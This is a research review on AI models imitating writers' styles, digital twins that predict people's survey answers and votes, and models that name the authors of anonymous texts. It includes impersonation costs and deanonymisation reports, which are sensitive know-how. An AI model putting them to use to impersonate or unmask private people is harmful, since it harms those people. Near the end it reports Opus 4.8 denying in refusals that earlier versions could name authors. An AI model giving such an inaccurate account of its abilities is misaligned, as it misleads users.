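Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. That median is about 0.3% of the roughly $25,000 that the writers in the study would have charged for a manuscript of that length. Money is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to imitating a novelist's style for a page. But the $81 covers only raw text, not the planning, selecting and editing needed to produce a novel, and the experiment tested only short excerpts.

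### Telling an imitation from the original

In the fidelity test, readers knew which passage was the original and chose the closer of two imitations. The 74% preference for the fine-tuned model means that its imitation was usually closer than the trained writer's, but both could still have been far from the author's writing. To find out whether readers can tell an imitation from the real thing, researchers would have to mix unlabelled passages by the author with the imitations and ask readers to pick out the genuine ones.

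In a test of this kind published in 2023, philosophers fine-tuned GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, on the writings of Daniel Dennett, who was known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each one. Experts on Dennett's work then had to pick his real answer from the five.

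The 25 experts chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants were close to guessing when they tried to tell the machine's answers from a human philosopher's.

The Dennett model therefore fooled experts about half the time, but it was still distinguishable from Dennett. The result for ordinary participants is weaker evidence about the model, because people who don't know how Dennett writes or what he thinks have little to compare an answer with. The test also measured content as well as style, since an expert could reject a well-written answer for expressing a view Dennett would never have held.

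There is some evidence that experts would find the task harder if the experiment were repeated with newer models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an article in *The New Yorker* reporting that even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers from their experiment after revealing which texts were AI-generated, and many no longer felt confident that they could recognise good AI writing. But this evidence is about telling human writing from AI writing, which is a different task from telling Atwood's writing from an imitator's.

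The low AI-detection rates also don't show whether the fine-tuned texts would pass authorship verification. Scoring the 30 excerpts with LUAR or LambdaG, alongside the human imitations and unused passages by the authors, would help answer this.

### How close skilled human imitators come

Perhaps no outsider can match an author's own writing, so a language model's imitations are better compared with pastiche, in which a skilled person deliberately writes in someone else's style. If good human imitators also fail a stylometric test, a model's failure may reflect how hard imitation is rather than a particular weakness of language models.

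The Romanian novelist Mateiu Caragiale left a novel, *Sub pecetea tainei* ("Under the Seal of Secrecy"), unfinished when he died in 1936. In the 1970s, a rumour spread in literary circles that someone had found the ending, and readers briefly thought it might be genuine. Then the writer Radu Albala admitted he had written it to fool experts.

*Analyzing Large Language Models’ pastiche ability* (Dinu, Florescu and Dinu) compared Albala's ending with continuations by six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models were given the unfinished novel in the prompt and were not fine-tuned. The paper measured how similarly two texts use function words, with a higher score meaning a closer match. The ending by Albala, a professional writer who had set out to deceive, scored 0.66 against Caragiale's novel. The models scored between 0.47 and 0.63, so the best was only slightly behind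 Albala.

The ending still showed traces of Albala's own style. The researchers trained a classifier on five texts by each man, and it attributed the ending to Albala with a probability of 72%. An earlier classifier, from 2008, had also attributed it to him, but with a probability of only 50.56%, barely better than chance. With so few texts to learn from, neither percentage is very reliable. A separate comparison found that the ending was closer to Caragiale's writing than any of Albala's other texts were.

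A 2012 study that Dinu and colleagues summarise measured four of Caragiale's imitators, including Albala, and found that their texts were closer to one another than to Caragiale's. This may be because the imitators all exaggerated the same obvious features, or because they wrote decades after Caragiale and shared the language of their own time. Researchers see a similar pattern in language models, whose imitations of different people tend to resemble each other, although the reasons may differ.

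The fine-tuned models beat good writers, but those writers were producing short commissioned pieces in the style of authors they had not necessarily studied, while Albala was a devoted follower of Caragiale. Beating the commissioned writers is impressive, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model can beat the best human pastiche.

### Fine-tuning on private people

There is very little evidence on whether fine-tuning would work as well for people who have published no books, though that question matters more for impersonation.

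A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that used authorship verification to score fine-tuned imitations of private people. The main tests on private people used prompts. Gupta and Ishihara mention fine-tuning on each author as an alternative and cite two studies from 2024 that found it effective for personalised text. They left it out because criminals are likely to prefer cheap methods that require little skill. Wang and colleagues also say fine-tuning can bring a model closer to a person's style, but consider it impractical when time is short.

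Better personalisation in other studies doesn't necessarily mean a closer match in style. Sawant points out that earlier benchmarks for personalised text did not use authorship verification. One of the best known, LaMP, scores models on how accurately they complete seven tasks. A model can score higher on such tasks by learning what a person likes to write about.

The closest evidence is the messaging experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which friends still preferred the volunteer's real replies over those of a small fine-tuned model. The experiment tested only one volunteer and a small model, so we can't tell from it what a larger model could do.

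Training once on 100,000 words of someone's emails would cost about $3 at the price Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, $25 per million tokens. Getting the emails would usually be harder. Someone who writes a lot at work might produce that much in a few years, and an employer or anyone who broke into the account could have access to all of it. A stranger with three of the person's Amazon reviews would have about 2,100 words, far less than any amount Chakrabarty and colleagues tested.

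Fine-tuning would probably still make such imitations harder to detect, because it weakens the default style that makes prompted models recognizable. It is much less certain that they would also pass as the work of the person being imitated. A good test would fine-tune a model on different amounts of one person's writing, from a few thousand words up, and compare the results with that person's texts left out of the training data, with prompted imitations, and with imitations by someone who knows the person well.

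## Predicting a person's answers and decisions

A digital twin of a person should give the answers that person would give, whether or not the wording resembles theirs. Researchers test twins by asking them questions that the real person has answered. The results range from poor to fairly good, depending on the questions and the scoring method.

### How a digital twin works

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made digital twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality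 test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again.

To get a twin's answer, the researchers put the person's transcript into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person and asked it a survey question. The prompt didn't include the person's answer to that question, and the researchers dropped survey questions that largely repeated an interview question. They then compared the twin's answer with the person's.

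The model can still find some answers in the transcript. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored GSS questions, and that the answer could be inferred for about four in ten. An example of such an inference is that somebody who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used survey answers instead of interviews. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions, covering personality, knowledge, reasoning and attitudes to money. Each twin's prompt contained most of one person's answers, but the researchers held back the answers to 88 questions for testing. The 88 questions came from classic experiments on errors of judgement and from a shopping exercise with 40 products. Participants answered them again in a fourth session a few weeks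 later. The data are public, so other researchers have tested twins of the same people.

Park and colleagues counted a GSS answer as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly. Toubia and colleagues did the same for yes-or-no questions, but gave partial credit for close answers on a scale:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

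If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. An average accuracy of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the twins gave the person's exact answer 72% of the time.

### Normalised accuracy

To allow for people's inconsistency, researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the twin / accuracy of the person's own repeat answers

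The normalised accuracy of Toubia and colleagues' twins is 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88, with near misses counted as partly right in both figures. The original 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study reported 0.85 on the GSS.

These figures look better than they are, because a twin that knows nothing would still score far above zero. In Twin-2K-500, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.59, since a random yes or no is right half the time and a random point on a scale is often fairly close. Its normalised accuracy is 0.59 / 0.82 = 0.72. Rescaling the twins' score, with guessing as the floor and people's own consistency as the ceiling, gives

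(0.717 − 0.592) / (0.817 − 0.592) ≈ 0.56

The twins were therefore only a little over halfway between guessing and the real people's consistency.

Test-retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit either. Suppose someone undecided about a question answers at random, saying yes 80% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a twin that always says yes will match 80% of their answers. Its normalised accuracy would be 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a twin has captured everything about a person.

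### High accuracy without capturing anyone

A more serious problem is that a twin can be accurate without distinguishing between people. In this invented example, four people rate a product from 1 to 7.

| Person | Real answer | Twin's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| David | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The average error is 0.5, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.92. But the twins can't tell who likes the product more. Both sets of answers average 5.5, and the correlation depends on whether people who are above the average in reality are also above it in the simulation. Multiplying each person's two deviations from 5.5 and adding up the results gives

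(−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.5)(0.5) + (0.5)(−0.5) + (0.5)(0.5) = 0

so the correlation across people is zero. Predicting 5.5 for everybody would also give an accuracy of 0.92. This average-answer baseline contains no information about any individual, but it scores well whenever most people answer alike.

Correlation only helps if researchers calculate it across people, one question at a time. If they calculate it across questions for each person, a model can score well by giving the answers most people give.

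### Testing twins on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Twin-2K-500 participants with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The outcomes came from 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. Companies were already selling simulated respondents by then. Simile, a startup that grew out of Park and colleagues' work, has since raised $100 million.

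| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The survey record, with answers to over 500 questions, improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and the gain over demographics alone was not statistically significant. The record helped more with the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people on a typical question. (The model without personal data scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

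Accuracy and correlation can improve by very different amounts. On a question about feeling a lack of control, giving the twins the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins got much better at ranking people, but their predictions were not much closer to people's actual answers.

Changing the model didn't help. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

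They identified five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: a twin with the full record answered more like a twin with only demographic facts than like the real person.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
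- Ideological bias: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and made too few mistakes.

The Twin-2K-500 data contain examples of hyper-rationality. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the UN, 98.8% of the digital twins gave the right number. Another question described a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the patient but prevented a flu that had a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

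Twins can also reproduce human mistakes for the wrong reason. In a classic experiment, they showed a strong default effect, which is the tendency to stick with the preselected option. They didn't show it in a new experiment testing the same tendency. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the classic result from its training data.

The evidence for the first two distortions is slightly weaker than it looks, because human answers contain random variation that no model can predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by 0.132 from those of the demographic twins, by 0.175 from those of the model without personal data and by 0.252 from those of the real people. But in Twin-2K-500, people's repeat answers differed from their first ones by about 0.18. Even a good twin's answers would therefore differ somewhat from the real person's, and might well be closer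 to another model's.

The correlation of 0.20 also looks less poor when compared with what other methods can achieve using the same records. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each question, using the survey records and real answers of up to 650 participants. Its predictions for the remaining participants never reached a correlation of 0.29. The twins did about as well as this model did when trained on 180 people's answers, although the twins hadn't seen anyone's answers to the new questions. That could be useful to a researcher who wants a rough idea of who will like a product more, but it falls far short of reproducing each customer's answers.

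### Why richer descriptions help so little

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tried to work out what the twins were missing. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The person-by-item signal is how much they differ from others on a particular question after accounting for that tendency, and noise is whatever changes when they answer the same question again. Suppose the average rating for a fruit juice is 4 out of 7. Someone rates most things half a point higher than average, likes this juice two points less than that would suggest, and happens to be half a point more generous today. They will answer 4 + 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.

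Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate the size of each part. Of the variation around the average answers, 38.8% was noise, 6.4% was person signal and 54.8% was person-by-item signal. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the twins missed was stable information about the person rather than noise.

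A longer description of a person may not improve predictions, because a description helps only if it contains something relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is conscientious, careful with money and 43 years old doesn't help much in predicting whether they like a particular juice.

Ahn and colleagues also compared models with the average-answer baseline in four datasets. The baseline won every time.

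| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| US political survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

On Twin-2K-500, predicting the average answer for everyone gave a normalised accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the twins in this reanalysis. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting what most people say, but this doesn't improve its correlation across people. This difference largely explains why Toubia and colleagues' encouraging result seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' discouraging one.

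But a company asking a new question couldn't use this baseline in place of a twin, because the baseline requires other people's real answers to the same question. It is meant to show how much of a twin's accuracy could come from knowing people in general. The models used also limit the comparison, especially in the political survey, where GPT-3 made the predictions.

Richer descriptions can help a little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins could predict 0.10% of the variation around the average answers with no personal data, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full record, which is about double the share with demographics but still very low.

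Part of the problem is that the models don't make full use of the records. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records, training it on other participants' answers to each question. It predicted 9.0% of this variation in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, where the twins predicted 5.3%. The regression had the advantage of learning from real answers which parts of a record mattered for each question, but its results still show that the records contained relevant information that the twins missed.

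Fine-tuning on people's answers didn't solve this. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered, which reflects how well it matched particular opinions to particular people, fell from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%.

### Selecting and organising a person's answers

A short selection from someone's history could predict their answers better than the whole record if relevance matters more than quantity. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tested this in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, using the shopping exercise in Twin-2K-500, in which people saw a product and a price and said whether they would buy it.

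A language model first read the shopping questions and suggested six characteristics that might affect people's decisions. For each one, the program collected the relevant answers from a person's survey history. It then measured whether adding this evidence to the prompt improved the predictions:

gain = accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it

Two of the six characteristics passed when results were averaged over 20 people and 20 products: how hard someone tries to limit their spending, and whether they avoid common brands. Together they drew on only seven survey questions. The program also wrote a rule for when each should count, so a dislike of common brands mattered only for products that were clearly mainstream or distinctive.

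Deng and colleagues then tested the method on 30 new people and 20 new products. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, replacing the full survey record with the selected answers and the rule raised accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623. Measured against the same people's repeat answers, accuracy rose from 0.558 to 0.626. None of three other models, including the full-sized GPT-5.4, did detectably better with the full record than nano did with the selected answers and the rule.

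This is good evidence that a full record can contain too much irrelevant material for a model to use well. But the twins still predicted people's answers poorly. Guessing gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right, and people repeated 85% of their own answers. The improvement moved the twins from about 21% to 35% of the way from the first figure to the second. The test also covered only 30 people, 20 products and one kind of decision.

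Some of the gain may come from correcting the model's general tendency to buy too much or too little, which would improve accuracy even if the model got no better at telling people apart. Comparing the twins with the majority answer for each product, and measuring the correlation across people, would help separate these effects.

The same three researchers tried a more general approach in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026). They had a model rewrite each person's survey history as a three-part profile covering their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Across all 17 tasks in Twin-2K-500, with 100 people, predictions from the profiles scored higher than predictions from the original record, by 1.27 percentage points on GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 on GPT-5.4 mini.

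Most of this improvement came from the section on what people value, and most of it was on the shopping questions, which made up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues gave each task equal weight, only the improvement on GPT-5.4 mini remained statistically significant. Letting the model speculate more freely about a person's character gave no clear benefit. So far, selecting and organising people's answers has helped a little with shopping and hardly at all with the other tasks.

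### Which questions twins handle well

Twins do much better when their prompts contain information closely related to the question. In a later version of their study, Park and colleagues reran their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and used the GSS to compare several kinds of personal information.

| Source of the answer | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
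| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Here the best twins beat always guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, so Ahn and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every set of questions. These twins also largely avoided the first of Peng and colleagues' distortions. In a test with 200 participants, they agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal data 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with the simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%).

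A stronger model may explain some of this, but probably not most of it. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 69.0% with the same interviews and survey answers. The subject matter seems more important, because the GSS asks about religion, politics, family and work, which people also discuss in a long interview about their lives.

Results from the same study's economic games, in which people divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger, support this. The average error was 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own repeat choices gave 0.21. The two-hour interviews gave the model a lot of information about people's opinions but apparently nothing useful for predicting how they would play these games.

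Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got good results with a German household survey on subjects such as work, family and household equipment. They made twins of 500 people and tested the twins on 183 held-out questions. The best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times Peng and colleagues' figure, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Including more of a person's answers in the prompt helped, but the gains were smaller once it contained the most informative three quarters. Giving the model the original questions and answers worked better than giving it a written summary.

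This result probably differs from Peng and colleagues' mainly because of the questions. The German survey has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone, so the prompt is likely to include answers to questions similar to the held-out one. Someone's job, income and household are good predictors of other facts of their daily life. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new subjects, which is a harder test and closer to how a company would use twins to try out a new product.

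The Twin-2K-500 results vary in the same way. The person-by-item signal that the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variation around the average answers on ten questions about support for government policies, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects. The records include people's political party and ideology, which are closely related to their views on policy.

Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers correlated less closely with people's own answers on political questions than on others, so twins may not be good at predicting political answers in general. Some of the study's political questions were less direct, such as how people felt about someone who donates to both parties. Twins also did worse on questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer, and better on questions about personality, conflict and reasoning.

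On the Dutch panel, Jia and colleagues found that twins came closest to the real spread of answers on family, politics and religion, and did worse on leisure and social life. The twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for people whose answers followed a common pattern, as one would expect if much of their accuracy came from knowing the usual answer. When the researchers sorted the real people and the twins into groups with similar answers, the groupings hardly matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the best of twelve setups scored 0.133 on the recurring questionnaires, and most scored about 0. A company that used these twins to identify types of customer would probably find the wrong types.

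### Simulated politicians, central bankers and judges

Public officials leave long records of what they say and decide, so researchers can check a simulation against real decisions instead of survey answers. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested simulations against 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, received basic facts about a member, including their national party and European group, along with speeches from the debate, from which the names of politicians and parties had been removed. The model was chosen because its training data ended before the first vote, so it couldn't have memorised the results.

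About 77% of the votes were in favour, so a model could be right most of the time by always predicting "for". Kreutner and colleagues therefore used the weighted F1 score. For each kind of vote, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predictions of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of real votes of that kind that the model finds. The weighted score averages these according to how common each kind of vote is. Always predicting "for" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for those votes and 0 for the rest. The weighted score is then 0.77 × 0.87 ≈ 0.67. The model scored 0.793.

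This is a clear improvement, but much of it comes from knowing how parties vote. A member's national party was the most useful fact in the prompt. Predicting that every member follows the party line would be equivalent to the average-answer baseline, and a simulation would have to beat it to show that it had captured individuals. The simulated members broke with their European group about as often as real ones did, but that doesn't show that the model correctly predicted who would rebel on which votes. The model also almost never predicted abstentions, and it did worst on parties at the far left and far right.

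*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) gives a model each member's past tweets, has it write new ones, and uses the new tweets to predict votes and estimate how likely members are to cross party lines. Predicting who will cross party lines is a better test of how faithfully the model imitates a member than predicting votes in general, because a member's party isn't enough to predict it.

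In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 of the 19 officials who take part in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Both researchers work for companies, one of them an investment firm. For each question, a program looked up the most relevant statements from an official's speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts and gave them to GPT-4o mini. The researchers placed the model's answers on a scale from "dovish" (inclined to cut rates) to "hawkish" (inclined to raise them).

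The resulting order matched the officials' reputations fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.63, which means that about 82% of the pairs of officials were in the right order. But the simulation was no better at ranking the officials than simply averaging the numerical representations of each official's past statements, which gave the same score.

Helm and Dassori also told the simulated officials about inflation, unemployment and the current interest rate before each meeting from 2022 to 2025. Their combined answers correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates 69% of the time, compared with 47% for the base rate. The statements in the prompt all dated from before the meeting, but GPT-4o mini came out in 2024 and may have learned about some of the earlier decisions in training. More importantly, the researchers scored the committee's decision and not each member's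 vote, so a simulation could predict the decision correctly even if it confused the members with one another.

Judges' questions are harder to score, because a judge could reasonably ask many different things at any point in an argument. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play US Supreme Court justices in 62 cases from 2024, so that lawyers could use them for practice. Given the facts of a case and the argument so far, the models had to write what a particular justice would say next. People then compared pairs of responses for realism. Counting ties as half a win, responses from the best system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 55.6% of their comparisons, while the justices' real words won 41.1%. One reason is that real justices sometimes make procedural remarks, while the models nearly always ask about the substance of the case.

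The simulated justices were less convincing when a lawyer behaved strangely. Zhang and colleagues altered some arguments so that the lawyer insulted the court's customs, made provocative political remarks or suddenly argued for the other side. The best models objected to the insults less than 40% of the time, and to the political remarks and the switches of side less than 10% of the time. The models also asked fewer kinds of questions than the real justices.

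The models showed little sign of having captured individual justices. Adding a description of a justice's legal philosophy and political leaning made no noticeable difference to how hostile or friendly the questions were. GPT-4o did ask more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which fits earlier research on the two men. A high realism score shows only that the questions are plausible. To measure persona fidelity, researchers would need to check whether the questions written for Alito resemble his real questions more than they resemble the other eight justices' questions.

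## Recognising who wrote a text

A language model that can name the author of a short text has learned something about that author, even if it cannot write the same way. Recognition is usually easier than imitation. Many readers could identify a page of Hemingway, but few could write one that would convince a scholar. When a model imitates someone badly, a recognition test can help show whether it never learned the person's habits or learned them but failed to use them.

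Training encourages models to learn such habits. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposes a benchmark for identifying authors, points out that a model learns to predict the next word, which is much easier if it can identify the writer. Online forums use "truesight" to mean naming an author without a list of candidates or a search. This can only work for people whose writing was in the model's training data with their names attached, so we can learn little from it about people who publish nothing under their own names.

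### Piper's tests of Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper ran the most discussed tests of this kind when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and described them in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026). She gave the model unpublished texts in several genres, told it not to search the web, and asked who wrote them. She also tried the texts on ChatGPT and Gemini.

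| Text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a column about a television series, 125 words | Correct | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Correct | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Correct | Correct | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Correct | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Correct | Correct | Not reported |

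A week earlier, the previous version of the model, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to another writer, Elizabeth Sandifer.

To keep the model from learning her name from her account, Piper used the chat site's incognito mode, with memory off and nothing about herself in the settings. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and she also got it through Anthropic's programming interface, which bypasses the chat site.

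The subjects of two of the texts gave the model some help. The column was obviously political commentary, which narrows the list of possible authors, and the application essay was about competitive policy debating. (The essay also needed a longer prompt, because Claude was reluctant to identify a student.) Subject matter is a weaker explanation for how the model recognised the author of the film review, because Piper had never published one.

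The models' explanations for their answers were often nonsense. Claude wrote that the film under review was a famous favourite of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with their time and money), which Piper doubts. ChatGPT wrote that the application essay clearly came from someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. A model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards without any access to how it reached its answer, so these explanations don't show which features of the text the models used.

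Opus 4.7 failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, but it often named people in the same social circle. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, including Piper. For other passages by the same friend, it named other mutual friends, and it mistook a second friend for another of Piper's friends. Piper concludes that people pick up habits of style from their subculture, and that these habits can narrow down an author surprisingly far.

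### Attempts to repeat the result

The columnist Megan McArdle tried the same thing for the *Washington Post* (FlowingData, *writing style as your digital fingerprint*, 2026). Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. To identify her as the author, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier, and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. It needed as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some of the most specific biographical details.

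The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, tested models on three short passages: a paragraph from an unpublished post about a child giving up dairy, 55 words about a family holiday, and an email about the fans at a dance. Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each named the author of all three, which suggests the ability was less specific to Opus 4.7 than Piper's results implied. None of these models recognised four drafts of the blogger's 2003 college application, although each was over 300 words long. In 2023, jefftk had needed custom code and an exported collection of posts to identify people on one forum, whereas this test took a one-line prompt.

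McArdle and jefftk have both published a great deal, but Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result despite being "one of the most minor Internet personalities". The test text was two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, which Stevens had written almost nothing about. Opus 4.7 named Stevens at least 90% of the time on the first day but only about 15% of the time the next day, under what seemed to be the same conditions. Other people who tried the text also got mixed results, and several got the names of better-known writers from the same online community.

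In Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the model correctly named the author of a few short messages about half the time. It easily picked the author from a list of about 20 Finns. But some of the messages were about the experiment itself and contained a Finnish word, which gave strong clues to who might have written them.

Some of the successes and failures may come from information outside the text. Claude's incognito mode still gives the model the user's saved custom instructions, and one user found that it also supplied an approximate location. A reader of Piper's article at first got only wrong names from the model, most of which were on a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model named Piper every time.

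Some attempts clearly failed. Mills, who had blogged on Tumblr for more than ten years, reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Claude couldn't identify a published blog post from its full text, even though the text accidentally included the blog's title. One of Mills's readers, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing online, found Opus 4.7 hopeless at recognising their own travel writing.

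These tests are all informal, and people are more likely to write about a startling success than a wrong guess. The reports show that Opus 4.7 can sometimes name the author of a short unpublished text, but not how often it would correctly name a typical blogger.

### Recognising a person or a circle

Many of the wrong guesses were writers from the real author's circle, a loose group of bloggers interested in rationality, policy and effective altruism. Mills argues that the model recognises the style of such a group and then names its best-known member. That would explain why Piper, one of the best-known writers in her group, found that the model often identified her texts correctly but attributed her friends' texts to the wrong person.

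Asking models who wrote a text can be a misleading test of how well they recognise style. Before publishing a new post, the blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 answered correctly, but five of the other eight named Scott Alexander, a much more famous blogger. If Scott Alexander had run the test on a post of his own, those five models might have looked excellent at recognising style.

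Most of these tests leave out how often a model names someone who did not write the text. Suppose an anonymous passage is equally likely to have come from any of 50 writers in a circle, and a model names Piper for every passage she wrote and for a tenth of the passages by each of the other 49 (invented numbers). The model would score 100% on a test that used only her writing. Across the whole circle, its answer "Piper" would be right only about 17% of the time, because for every passage it correctly attributed to her, it would wrongly attribute 4.9 others on average.

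A reader of Piper's article suggests a more specific version of this problem. Piper has long tested new models by asking them to guess who wrote a text, and few other people do this. If Claude's training data included accounts of her tests, her name would be a good guess whenever someone asks Claude who wrote a text that sounds vaguely like hers. The same explanation could apply to jefftk, who had also written about identifying anonymous authors.

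This may have contributed to Piper's results, but it can't explain all the reports. It doesn't fit McArdle well, because there is no sign that she was known for such tests before. Her results also depended on the length of the text, and the model wouldn't have needed over 1,000 words of fiction if it had simply guessed the sort of person who runs such tests. Somebody else could easily check the explanation for Piper by using her prompt to submit texts by a dozen similar writers and counting how often the model wrongly names her.

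For each of five recent posts by a Finnish blogger, Opus 4.7 ranked the right name first among its five guesses. The other four were always people from the blogger's community, some of whom wrote quite differently. Another Finn in that community said Claude keeps mistaking his writing for the blogger's. The model may have worked out that the writer was Finnish and from this community, then chosen the best-known person who fits. Or it may have recognised the blogger's style and filled the other places with associates.

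### Opus 4.8 and later models

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. The release announcement described honesty as one of the model's most prominent improvements (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.8*). People who had tested Opus 4.7 found the new version much worse at naming authors. It refused far more often, and one person whom Opus 4.7 had named never got a correct answer from it. In some refusals, it also denied that earlier versions of Claude had ever had the ability to name authors.

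Another user's results were less consistent. Opus 4.8 named this user from 500 words of a forthcoming post, after the user had removed the most obvious clues. On a different post, the model guessed only after four messages of persuasion, and its first twenty names didn't include the right one. Opus 4.7 had answered the same prompt correctly without persuasion.

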